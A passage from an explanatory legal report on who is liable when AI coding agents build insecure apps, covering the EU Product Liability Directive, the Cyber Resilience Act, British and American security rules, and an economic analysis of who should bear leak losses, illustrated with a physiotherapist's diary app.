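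| Lithuania, Poland | Drafts available according to Jones Day, no significant progress according to Faegre Drinker | June 2026 |
| Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Romania | Drafting or preparing | June 2026 |
| France, Spain, Belgium and eight others | No significant progress | June 2026 |

In a country that misses the deadline, Anna can't rely on the Directive itself against the physiotherapist or a platform, because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. She might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

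### Whether the app is a product

Software is a product under the Directive whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The recitals, which precede the articles and explain them, exclude information from the definition of a product, including "the mere source code of software". The blog KI-Codex, summarising an argument by a commentator named Brenner, takes this to mean that code is information until a machine can execute it. On this reading, the code the agent shows the physiotherapist is information, but her patients are using software once the platform runs that code at a public address.

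Services are not products either, so the physiotherapist could argue that the diary is merely part of the treatment she provides. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide where the line between software and services falls. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), the European Law Institute, an independent body that works on law reform, suggests asking who mainly uses the software. It explains that someone who drives her own car uses a product, whereas a taxi passenger buys a service. For software, the Institute considers who chose it, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the result. The answers for the diary are mixed, because the physiotherapist chose it and reads the results, but Anna decides when to write and what to enter.

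The physiotherapist could be liable even if the diary is part of a service. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital had made its own fluid for preparing donated kidneys, and a defective batch ruined a kidney. The Court of Justice held that product liability could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid. The Directive now covers people who make a product for their own use and first use it in a business. Januschewsky assumes the rules don't cover tools he builds only for himself, because he doesn't put them on the market, but this provision may cover them if he uses them for work. The Institute warns that the Court might not extend *Veedfald* to software closely interwoven with a service.

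The supply or use must also be commercial. A free app can meet this test. The diary does because it belongs to a paid practice, but a choir member's free app for the choir normally doesn't. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data in exchange for it and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility with other software.

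### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A security vulnerability can make a product defective. The maker's skill doesn't matter, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. According to the European Law Institute, a claimant can point to a danger that people could reasonably expect not to exist, without having to examine the code or show how someone should have written it.

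The Institute adds that some errors in software are unavoidable, so an app isn't necessarily defective just because it caused harm. It might be hard to decide whether a subtle flaw in a login system makes an app defective. But a health app that lets any stranger delete a user's diary is clearly defective, since hardly anyone would expect it to allow that.

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive requires courts to presume some of these unless the defendant proves otherwise.

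| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
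| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. A platform might have to produce the builder's conversations with the agent and the agent's logs, which sometimes record a risk that the agent left unfixed. The law firm Freshfields reports that developers fear having to reveal source code, though courts can protect trade secrets. A defendant only has to disclose evidence it holds, so a patient who sues the physiotherapist alone may not get the platform's logs.

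Patients don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. Faegre Drinker found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts had dropped the word "excessive" from this test, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. According to Jones Day, Sweden believes the presumptions in effect reverse the burden of proof. They would help little in proving that an access rule was missing, which an expert can demonstrate in minutes, but they could help a great deal in proving that an agent was defective.

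### Defences, and why a contract doesn't help

Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the particular manufacturer knew is irrelevant, so the physiotherapist cannot use this defence just because she had never heard of row-level security. Member states may drop this defence, and Finland's draft does.

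A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But the defence fails if the cause was software, or the lack of a security update, that was still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer who can supply updates has that control. The Directive doesn't oblige the physiotherapist to update her app, but if researchers discover a flaw in one of the app's packages and she leaves it there, she can be liable for the harm it causes.

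Once the patient has proved that the defect caused her injury, the manufacturer owes her the same compensation even if an attacker was involved, but it may owe less if she was careless, for example by neglecting to install an update.

Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. Lovable's limit of twelve months' fees would therefore have no effect on Anna's claim, and neither would any disclaimer in the diary app.

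The ban protects only the injured person. If the physiotherapist pays a patient €30,000 and then seeks a contribution from the platform, the platform can still rely on its contract with her, which might limit her claim to $300. Under the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the parties' shares depend mainly on who caused the damage, unless something else determines them.

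A patient has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's launch, even if the builder abandoned the app long before then.

### The physiotherapist as manufacturer

The Directive defines a manufacturer as any person or company that develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. The German bill has almost the same wording. The physiotherapist had the diary designed and made, and if it carries her practice's name, she also presents herself as its maker. Januschewsky reads the definition the same way, counting a one-person business that sells its own app as a manufacturer.

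The physiotherapist is very likely to be a manufacturer, because the definition contains no exception for amateurs or small businesses. The argument against this reading is based on the law's purpose. According to the recitals, strict liability is meant to distribute the risks of modern technological production fairly, and courts should help claimants because manufacturers "have expert knowledge". The physiotherapist has no such knowledge and can't inspect the software she ordered. But a court can't use a recital to add an exception to the definition.

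She is also liable for parts that other people made. A typical app contains free packages that volunteers wrote. If one of these packages makes the diary defective, she is liable, but a volunteer who supplied it outside any business is not. The Directive allows member states to set up a scheme to compensate victims if she can't pay, but doesn't require one.

### The platform as the maker of a faulty part

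A patient who sues the physiotherapist can also sue whoever supplied a defective component. A component can be intangible, and it can be a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The database and login fit this definition well, since the diary would not work without them.

It is harder to show that these services were defective. Supabase could argue that its database worked as configured. A patient might reply that Supabase's old default, which left new tables open to outside requests, was unsafe. Supabase has since changed that default for new projects, but under the Directive, a better later version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

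Most flaws are in the code that the agent wrote. That code is hard to call a "component" because it makes up nearly all of the app. The agent itself is a tool used to make the app and is not part of it.

A patient could instead argue that the platform developed the app and is therefore its manufacturer alongside the physiotherapist. The definition allows this because it covers both the company that makes a product and the one that has it made. For example, a factory that makes kettles and the supermarket that puts its brand on them can both be manufacturers. The platform would respond that it has a defence because the physiotherapist, who pressed "publish", placed the app on the market. The patient could then argue that the platform had already supplied the app when it delivered it to the physiotherapist for use in her business. No court has yet had the chance to rule on these arguments under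 the new rules.

If the code does count as a component, the platform has a further defence, because a component's maker is not liable for a defect that came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The platform could point to the physiotherapist's one-paragraph request, which did not mention access rules. But omitting access rules is different from telling the agent to leave the diary open, and the agent did most of the designing. Deng and colleagues traced very few flaws to insecure instructions, though their evidence on this was incomplete.

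If the physiotherapist and the platform are both liable, a patient can collect her full compensation from either, including damages for pain, which defendants in California would split. If she collects it all from the platform, it is up to the platform to seek a contribution from the physiotherapist.

### The agent as a defective product

A patient may have a better claim against the platform if she argues that its agent is itself a defective product because it writes unsafe code. Freshfields expects the provider of an AI system to count as its manufacturer in most cases. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, likewise concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. Under the European Law Institute's test, the agent is a product rather than a service because the builder chooses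 it, decides when to run it and writes the prompts. The contract also makes the builder responsible for checking the agent's output.

A court must consider the needs of a product's intended users, which helps patients' case. When a platform's builders are mostly in non-technical roles, as Lovable's are, the company can foresee that they will publish code they haven't read. Contract terms that require them to review the code amount to a warning, and a warning doesn't cure a defect. The patient needn't have bought or used the agent, because the Directive protects anyone injured by a defective product.

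The platform could object that code is text, and that the law doesn't make people strictly liable for text. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The European Law Institute would apply that ruling to an AI that displays someone else's recipe, but not to one that composes a harmful recipe itself. Code that an agent writes is closer to the composed recipe. According to KI-Codex, Brenner similarly argues that AI output is not a product but can be a symptom of a defective one.

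It is harder to say how safe an agent has to be, because even the best agents produce flaws and the public isn't entitled to expect perfect code. The Institute notes that lawyers disagree about whether courts may compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit. If they may, the replay by Deng and colleagues is strong evidence for patients, because it showed that a platform could prevent many flaws cheaply. Otherwise, a patient's strongest claim would be based on an elementary failure, such as a login page that accepts any password.

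The platform could also deny that its agent caused the injury, because a person decided to publish the app. The Institute expects causation to be difficult when an AI's output merely prompted a human decision, and national law still governs much of that question. But the physiotherapist couldn't assess the code the way a doctor might assess an AI's diagnosis, and the platform had designed its service for people like her.

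In the Institute's closest example, which appears in a footnote, someone asks an AI to write firmware, the software inside a device, installs it and finds that it damages the device. The Institute suggests that product liability might cover this. The example supports the view that an AI can be defective because it writes bad code, but it involves one step fewer than the diary example, because the person who used the AI also suffers the damage.

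If a court accepted this argument and found one version of an agent defective, people injured by other apps built with it might be able to rely on the finding. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that when a series of pacemakers has a potential defect, each one can count as defective without proof that it would have failed. The Directive's recitals preserve that possibility. Injured people would still have to prove that the defect caused their own injury, which could be hard because the same agent often produces safe code on another attempt.

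A model developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a component of the agent. The developer would probably blame the platform's harness, as it might in an American court.

The platform's location affects whether a patient can collect compensation. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive lets the patient also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither is in the EU, the patient can sue a company that stores, packs or ships the goods. A builder who subscribes to an American platform online may have dealt with none of these. Collecting from Lovable, which is Swedish, could therefore be easier than collecting from a platform with no assets in Europe.

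Of the three routes, the claim against the physiotherapist has the clearest support in the Directive's text. The argument that the platform's agent is defective looks stronger than the argument about components, because the agent is the product the platform sells. Kemper, in *Bad vibes for vibe coding*, expects liability to become the main remedy for insecure vibe-coded products because regulators seldom check software before it does damage. That may be right for physical injuries, but it is too hopeful for leaks, because the Directive doesn't cover some of the losses they cause.

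### Leaked diaries and deleted diaries

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers the destruction or corruption of private data, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property that people use only for work.

| What happens | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| A stranger copies Anna's diary and she worries about it | No |
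| Anna develops a medically recognised illness because of the leak | Yes |
| Ben's employer reads the diary and dismisses him | No |
| An attacker deletes Anna's entries | Doubtful |
| A patient is hurt by exercises set without the deleted records | Yes, if the defect caused the injury |
| The physiotherapist loses her records and income | No |

Under the Directive's recitals, privacy infringements and purely financial losses should not trigger liability by themselves. The recitals also distinguish the destruction of data from leaks, and the European Law Institute confirms that the Directive does not protect data against "disclosure, copying or unauthorised access". Most of the incidents described earlier were leaks, so the Directive would not have compensated the people in those databases for the exposure itself.

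Anna can still claim under the GDPR, but mainly against the physiotherapist. If the platform doesn't host the diary, the company whose agent wrote the faulty rule might not have to pay her for the leak under either law.

Anna's position would change if the leak caused a psychiatric illness, which the recitals describe as a certified condition that affects a person's general health and could require therapy. She could then recover the cost of treatment and any wages she lost because of the illness. Compensation for suffering would depend on national law. She would have to prove that the leak caused the illness, and she probably couldn't rely on the presumption about typical damage, because most leaks don't make people ill. The platform could also argue that confidentiality isn't part of a product's "safety", a term the Directive connects with the harms it covers.

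If Ben becomes depressed after his dismissal, wages he loses because he is too ill to work may qualify for compensation, but wages he loses because he was dismissed do not.

Lithuania's draft omits the words "medically recognised", according to Jones Day. Read literally, the draft might let people claim for less serious distress. But member states cannot give claimants more protection than the Directive provides unless the Directive expressly allows it, so a defendant could challenge that reading.

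A leak can also lead to physical harm. If a violent former partner finds a patient's appointment times in the open database and attacks her at the clinic, her injuries are of a kind the Directive covers. The attacker's crime would not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but she would have to prove that he found her through the leak.

If an attacker deletes the diary, Anna loses entries that look like private data, but the physiotherapist also uses them to treat her. The Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if people also use it privately, and doesn't specify whose purposes count. On a literal reading, the physiotherapist's use rules out Anna's claim. Anna could reply that the exclusion should depend on her own use, because otherwise a business could defeat customers' claims just by working with their data. The recitals support the literal reading, since the exclusion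 exists to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. A family photo album that an agent wiped would be a much clearer case of private data.

Even if Anna won, she might receive little. Her claim would cover the cost of recovering or restoring the data, and there may be no loss if the physiotherapist has a free backup. A small claim is at least possible, because the new rules no longer make claimants bear the first €500 of property damage.

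The patient injured by the wrong exercises has the strongest case. If her damages are €30,000, she can claim the full amount from the physiotherapist as the app's manufacturer, and from the platform if a court accepts one of the arguments against it. Both would dispute whether the missing rule caused the injury, because the physiotherapist chose to continue treatment without the records. That defence is risky for the physiotherapist because it may amount to admitting professional negligence.

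### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made evidence easier to get and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims under national law. Because national fault rules can cover losses that product liability excludes, it might have helped some people with financial or privacy claims. But it would not have made those losses recoverable where national law did not already allow it, and its right to evidence applied only to high-risk AI systems, which probably would not include an ordinary coding agent.

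Some members of the European Parliament want the Commission to bring back the AI liability rules it withdrew. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. That Act regulates AI systems but doesn't give Anna a right to compensation from a platform, so it doesn't replace the withdrawn rules.

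### Britain

Great Britain is not adopting the new Directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old one, defines a product as goods or electricity. Lawyers generally take this definition to exclude software that people download or use online. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of the Act, partly because of AI and other digital products. Until Parliament changes the Act, a British patient would probably have to rely on negligence, contract or data protection law.

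Northern Ireland is due to implement the Directive but had made no significant progress by June, according to Faegre Drinker. If it implements the Directive before the 1987 Act changes, a patient in Belfast who is injured by an app could bring a strict liability claim that a patient in Glasgow probably could not.

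## Does any law require AI-built software to be secure by default?

Under negligence and product liability law, someone pays for harm after it has happened, and the prospect of paying is meant to make others careful. A duty to make software secure by default applies before any harm occurs. The maker must deliver the product in a safe state, without relying on the user to change a setting, and an authority can act on a diary table left open to strangers before any of them has read it. The duty covers copied diaries as well as deleted ones, and an injured patient can use a breach of it to help prove a defect.

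The law could require secure defaults when the diary app reaches Anna or when the platform's agent reaches the physiotherapist. The second requirement would probably prevent more leaks, because one platform's settings affect millions of projects. European law has concentrated on the first. Article 25 of the GDPR already requires the physiotherapist to keep patients' data closed by default, but it doesn't bind the company whose agent built the app. The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties for the makers of only some software.

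### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its technical requirements are in Annex I. According to the European Commission staff's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a product must reach the market "with a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The FAQs give the example of a microcontroller that leaves the factory with its network connections switched off. The equivalent for the diary would be a table that nobody can access until a rule allows it.

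Safe default settings would not fix a sign-in page that never checks passwords, because that fault is in the code. Annex I covers such faults separately by requiring protection against unauthorised access and confidentiality for stored data.

None of these requirements is absolute. The maker first assesses the risks, and may leave out a requirement that doesn't apply to the product if it justifies this in writing. The European Commission also accepts that no maker can remove every vulnerability. But a builder who sees a critical finding and presses "Publish anyway" would struggle to claim she didn't know about it.

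The Act also lets a maker and a business customer agree on less secure defaults for a tailor-made product. A platform might try to use this exception for an app that its agent wrote to one builder's description. The platform would need her explicit agreement to the different terms. The exception would not release her from her own duties when she supplied the app to patients.

After release, the maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly and give people a way to report flaws. It must normally provide security updates for free. When the risk is low, advice to turn off a feature may be enough, without a new version.

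These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. Like the Product Liability Directive's definition, the one reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* covers someone who has a product developed, but only if they also market it "under its name or trademark", whether for payment or free of charge. A physiotherapist who sells an app under her practice's name fits this definition. It would be harder than under the Directive to treat the platform as a second manufacturer, because the platform doesn't market the app as its own.

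Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. A product that reached the market before then is exempt from the main requirements unless its maker substantially modifies it afterward. An app published in 2026 with an open table could therefore remain available for years without breaching Annex I. The exception is the duty to report attacks, which began on 11 September 2026 and covers older products too.

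Article 64 allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Annex I or of the manufacturer's main duties. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to correct a product or take it off the market. Article 64 doesn't apply until December 2027, so the Act provides no fines for missed reports before then.

Amendments have not changed this. The European Union's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated text still has the original publication date of 20 November 2024, which usually means that the EU has corrected the wording without adding new rules. In 2025 a supplementary regulation exempted most motorcycles and similar vehicles. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page still gives December 2027 as the date the Act applies in full.

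### Which apps are covered

In July 2026 the Commission approved guidance on the Act's scope. The guidance does not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow it. The table applies the Act's text and the guidance to the kinds of software that builders and platforms supply.

| Software | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diary that patients open in a browser | No | Patients don't install it |
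| Diary that patients install on a phone, with a remote database | Yes | It is a product, and needs the database to work |
| Free choir app for phones, with no income | Probably not | No commercial activity |
| Tool that a company builds only for its own staff | No | The company doesn't supply it to anyone else |
| App-building platform used through a browser | No | It is an online service |
| Coding agent installed on a computer | Yes, as a tool | Whether its duties extend to the code it writes is unsettled |

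The first row leaves out most of the apps described so far. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance excludes web apps that people use only through a browser, unless the apps help another product work. It also excludes progressive web apps, which are websites that users can save to a phone's home screen. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that for the Act to apply, the maker has to supply the software to users, who then run it on their own systems.

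The distinction is not clear-cut, because Anna's browser also downloads the diary's code and runs it on her phone. An overview of the guidance, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, says that the Act covers software depending on where it runs, which taken literally would include much of the diary. But the same overview says browser apps are excluded, and the Act's recitals exclude websites that don't support a product, so a court would have good reason to agree with the Commission.

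Now suppose the physiotherapist has the agent turn the diary into a phone app. This is becoming common, judging by the rise in App Store submissions. Under the Act's recitals, when a phone app needs a database that its maker provides through a service it developed, that service is covered too. The security firm SCHUTZWERK, in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), sets out three conditions for such "remote data processing":

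- it happens at a distance from the user's device;
- the product could not perform one of its functions without it;
- the manufacturer developed the software, or someone did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

The maker's own software can meet these conditions even when it runs on rented infrastructure, but another company's generic storage normally doesn't. Supabase's database engine probably wouldn't count as part of the diary app, but the tables and access rules the agent wrote for the physiotherapist probably would. Even if a court decided that the access rules weren't part of the app, she would still have to assess the database as a security risk to it.

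The same open table could thus breach the Act when patients reach it through an installed app but not when they reach it through a web page, even though a stranger can copy the diaries either way. The difference arises because the EU regulates products under the Act and cloud services under a separate directive on network security, NIS2. NIS2 generally applies to cloud providers only if they are at least medium-sized, so neither law covers a sole practitioner's web app.

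A diary that used the pain scores to recommend treatment might fall outside the Act for a different reason. It could count as a medical device, and the Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules. Those rules have their own safety requirements, which a builder would find even harder to meet.

#### Hobby apps and internal tools

As under the Product Liability Directive, a free app can still be commercial. The recitals mention makers who earn money from related services, charge more for support than it costs, or require users to provide personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Since eight in ten of Lovable's builders hope to make money, the requirement that an app be commercial would exclude few of them.

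A hobbyist's choir app that needs members' email addresses to let them log in probably doesn't count as commercial, although it could on a literal reading of the condition about personal data. The condition seems aimed at apps that people get in exchange for their data, and the recital says only that requiring personal data "might" indicate commercial activity. Orrick reports that under the guidance, a donation link is also not enough to show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs.

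The Act does not cover tools that a company makes for its own use, because the company never puts them on the market. The video tool that the Thoughtworks marketer vibe coded would therefore not have had to meet the Act's requirements, no matter how many customers' files it exposed. However, the Product Liability Directive can cover such tools.

#### The platform and its agent

A platform that customers use through a browser is an online service, so it is not a product under the Act either. If the platform is large enough, NIS2 probably requires it to manage the security of its own service. That duty applies to faults like the one that opened Lovable's projects to other users, but no NIS2 rule specifically requires the apps an agent builds to have closed databases by default.

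Claude Code is an agent that people install on their own computers, but it can't work without Anthropic's remote model, so the program and much of the remote service probably count as one product. From December 2027, Anthropic would have to set secure defaults in any new version that counts as a substantial modification.

It isn't clear whether that duty covers the security of the code the agent writes. On a narrow reading, "configuration" means the tool's own settings, such as whether it asks before deleting files. The European Commission supports this reading by explaining that the maker of a component is responsible only for the settings it delivered, not for what another manufacturer later does with them. On a broader reading, an agent's security includes its effect on the apps it is meant to build. Makers have to consider foreseeable use, including by people without professional skills,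 so the product liability argument about builders who can't read code applies too.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product itself. The European Commission has not settled the point. The contents page of its March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), lists sections on source code, open-source software and remote processing, but none on code written by AI. Orrick, Addleshaw Goddard and SCHUTZWERK mention no such section in their accounts of the final guidance. The draft left the Cyber Resilience Act's relationship with the EU's AI Act for possible later guidance, and Orrick reports that this is still the plan.

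The Act defines software as computer code, regardless of who wrote it, so the builder's phone diary has to meet the same requirements as one coded by hand.

### Whether a one-person builder could comply

The Act's list of "important" products includes password managers but not diary apps, so the physiotherapist could assess her app herself without paying an outside body. If she released the phone version in January 2028, she would have the following duties.

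| Duty | What it would involve for the diary |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Writing down that a stranger might request every row, what prevents it and how she checked |
| Technical documentation | Describing the design, listing the main software packages and keeping the test results |
| Declaration and CE marking | Signing a statement that the app meets the requirements |
| Support period | Handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the app for less time |
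| Reporting | Telling the authorities when she learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw |

An agent could draft most of this paperwork in minutes, but she signs the declaration on her sole responsibility and can't tell whether it is true. If the agent left out an access rule when it built the app, it may also leave that rule out of the risk assessment. A disclaimer would help her no more than it does under the Product Liability Directive. According to SCHUTZWERK, neither cost nor her own willingness to take a risk is enough to justify leaving a flaw in the design.

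She could instead pay a specialist to check the app. Or the platform could give her a tested design that comes with a risk assessment and access rules she can't accidentally remove. There is some precedent for using templates this way, since the Commission lets a manufacturer reuse its assessments across similar products. But the Act doesn't require the platform to help her.

The support period may be a greater burden than the paperwork. Many builders will lose interest in an app long before five years have passed, and some platforms may close. The period can be shorter for an app with a short useful life, such as the European Commission's example of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. It can also end when a subscription ends, if the app stops working then. Neither exception would cover a builder who stops answering emails while patients keep using the diary.

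She can release an unfinished version for testing without meeting all the requirements, as long as it is available only for a limited time and carries a visible notice. She could use this exception for a trial with a few volunteers, but not to run her practice indefinitely on a diary labelled "beta".

#### Reporting attacks

The reporting duty already applies to phone apps on sale in the EU. A manufacturer who learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. They file all these reports through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

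The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone used it maliciously. Good-faith researchers found most of the leaks described earlier, so those discoveries alone would not have triggered this kind of report even if the apps had been installable. The GDPR's notification duty doesn't depend on malice, so a builder with a leaking phone app may have to notify the data protection authority but not ENISA. If criminals exploited the flaw, she may have to notify both.

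The deadlines start when the builder is reasonably certain of the attack. If her database keeps no useful logs, she may never be that certain, so the duty is easy to satisfy and does little for her patients.

#### Relief for very small firms

The physiotherapist's practice would be a microenterprise, which in EU law means fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets. The Act gives such firms some help:

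- authorities can't fine micro or small manufacturers for missing the 24-hour deadline;
- they can submit technical documentation in a simplified format;
- authorities must consider a firm's size when they set a fine;
- member states have to provide support such as training and a channel for questions.

It does not exempt them from the security requirements. In theory, a sole practitioner faces the same €15 million maximum fine as a large company, though a fine near that level would be plainly disproportionate.

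Smaller firms still have trouble complying despite this support. ENISA's work with them in the summer of 2026 found that more of them knew about the Act than could comply with it, cyberresilienceact.eu reports. Technical standards should eventually give them more concrete guidance. The two main standards were due by 31 October 2026, but others are not due until October 2027, less than two months before the Act fully applies.

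The Act covers apps supplied on the EU market wherever their makers live, and a manufacturer outside the EU also needs an importer or representative there. An American hobbyist who starts charging for a phone app and selects "all countries" in an app store could take on these duties without realizing it.

### Britain's codes and warnings

Since April 2024, British law has banned makers of connected consumer devices, such as smart doorbells, from giving every unit the same easily guessed default password. The law does not cover apps supplied on their own, whether people install them or open them in a browser.

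For software, the government relies mainly on voluntary codes. It published the Software Security Code of Practice with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025. Under the code's 14 principles, suppliers should test software before release, follow secure-by-default practices and tell customers how long support will last. The code is for companies that supply software to other organisations. A platform with business customers could follow it, but it offers little to someone who has just built an app for patients. A separate voluntary code covers app stores and the developers who use them.

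In a speech on 24 March 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne urged the security industry to develop safeguards quickly so that AI coding tools would become "a net positive for security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. Briefly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*, a digest of a Computer Weekly report, includes the warning that vibe coding "poses an intolerable risk for many organisations as things stand".

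Horne also saw an opportunity to improve on the vulnerable software that people have been writing by hand for decades. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* quotes him describing a "fundamental issue with the quality of technology we use". He wanted toolmakers to design and train their products from the start not to introduce vulnerabilities. This would place responsibility closer to the platform and the model developer than the Cyber Resilience Act does, but a speech creates no legal duty. In Britain, data protection law still sets the binding rule on defaults for a diary app, and that rule applies to the physiotherapist.

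### American pledges and purchasing rules

The United States has no general federal law requiring software to be secure by default. In 2023 President Biden's administration proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law. In May 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched its voluntary Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies.

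Companies that signed CISA's pledge promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including reducing default passwords and common types of vulnerability. The pledge covers online services as well as installed software, so its scope suits app-building platforms better than the European Act's does. The goal of reducing whole types of vulnerability also suits a company whose agent repeats the same mistake across many apps. But signing is voluntary, and CISA can't fine a company that falls short.

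The federal government had more power as a customer. From 2022 it required its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered stricter checks that would have required suppliers to send CISA evidence for their attestations.

President Trump removed those checks in June 2025. He kept instructions for NIST, the federal standards agency, to update its secure development guidance, and a plan for federal agencies to buy only consumer smart devices that carry a security label. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for attestations. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from a supplier, and may still ask for an attestation.

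Even the stricter version would have affected the diary app only indirectly, if a platform that sold its agent to a federal agency also improved the version everyone uses. The rules would have imposed no obligation on the physiotherapist or on platforms without government customers.

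## Who should bear the loss?

Legislatures could change who pays for a leak, and reformers have proposed several ways to do it. Any such rule should compensate people such as Anna and give whoever might have to pay a reason to prevent the harm. A rule can do one of these well and the other badly, especially when the person liable can't pay.

### Who can prevent a leak most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If the loss falls on someone else, that person will either overspend on prevention or not prevent it at all. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later reframed the question as who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

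In the diary app case, who should bear the loss depends on which precaution is at issue. The physiotherapist can easily keep health notes out of the app, and nobody else can make that choice for her. She would have to hire a specialist to get the access rule right, whereas the platform can improve its agent once for all its customers. Anna could leave her codeine out of the notes, but that would make the diary less useful for her treatment. The husband another patient mentioned can't take any precautions.

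The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy used a similar test. It placed responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes" and not on end users, according to Tidelift's *Software liability changes are coming. Are you ready*. The physiotherapist is hard to place under this test because she is both an end user of the platform and the supplier of the diary.

### When the builder has little to lose

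As an invented example, suppose an app has a 5% chance of a leak that would do $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 audit would cut the chance to 1%. The audit would lower the expected harm from $5,000 to $1,000. That $4,000 reduction is more than the audit's price, so the audit is worth buying.

Now suppose the builder owns only $10,000, so she can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. She expects to pay 5% of $10,000, or $500, without the audit and $100 with it. The audit saves her $400 but costs $2,000, so she skips it.

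Shavell (1986) worked out this effect formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up risky activities too readily. In this example, the audit and the risk that remains after it cost society $3,000, but the builder will publish the app without an audit if it is worth more than $500 to her.

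Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a builder who takes proper care is not liable for negligence. The table assumes that buying the audit counts as proper care.

| What the builder owns | Saved by the audit under strict liability | Saved by the audit under negligence | Does she buy it for $2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $400 | $500 | No |
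| $45,000 | $1,800 | $2,250 | Only under negligence |
| $100,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

Real builders have other reasons to be careful. A physiotherapist cares about her patients and could lose her reputation. But the model also assumes that every leak leads to a successful claim, and the published accounts of leaks from AI-built apps mention hardly any claims. If only one leak in ten led to a payment, an audit would save a builder with $100,000 only $400 under strict liability, so that builder would skip it too.

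She has little reason to buy insurance either. Without the audit, a fair premium for full cover would be $5,000. Nine-tenths of that would pay for losses she could never have paid herself, so that money would benefit her patients.

### What a platform's check changes

Suppose the platform adds an automatic check that costs $20 per app and cuts the chance of a leak from 5% to 2%. In an app like this one, the check prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Most apps hold nothing sensitive, but even if only one in 100 could do this much damage, the platform would spend $2,000 on checks for every $3,000 of expected harm prevented.

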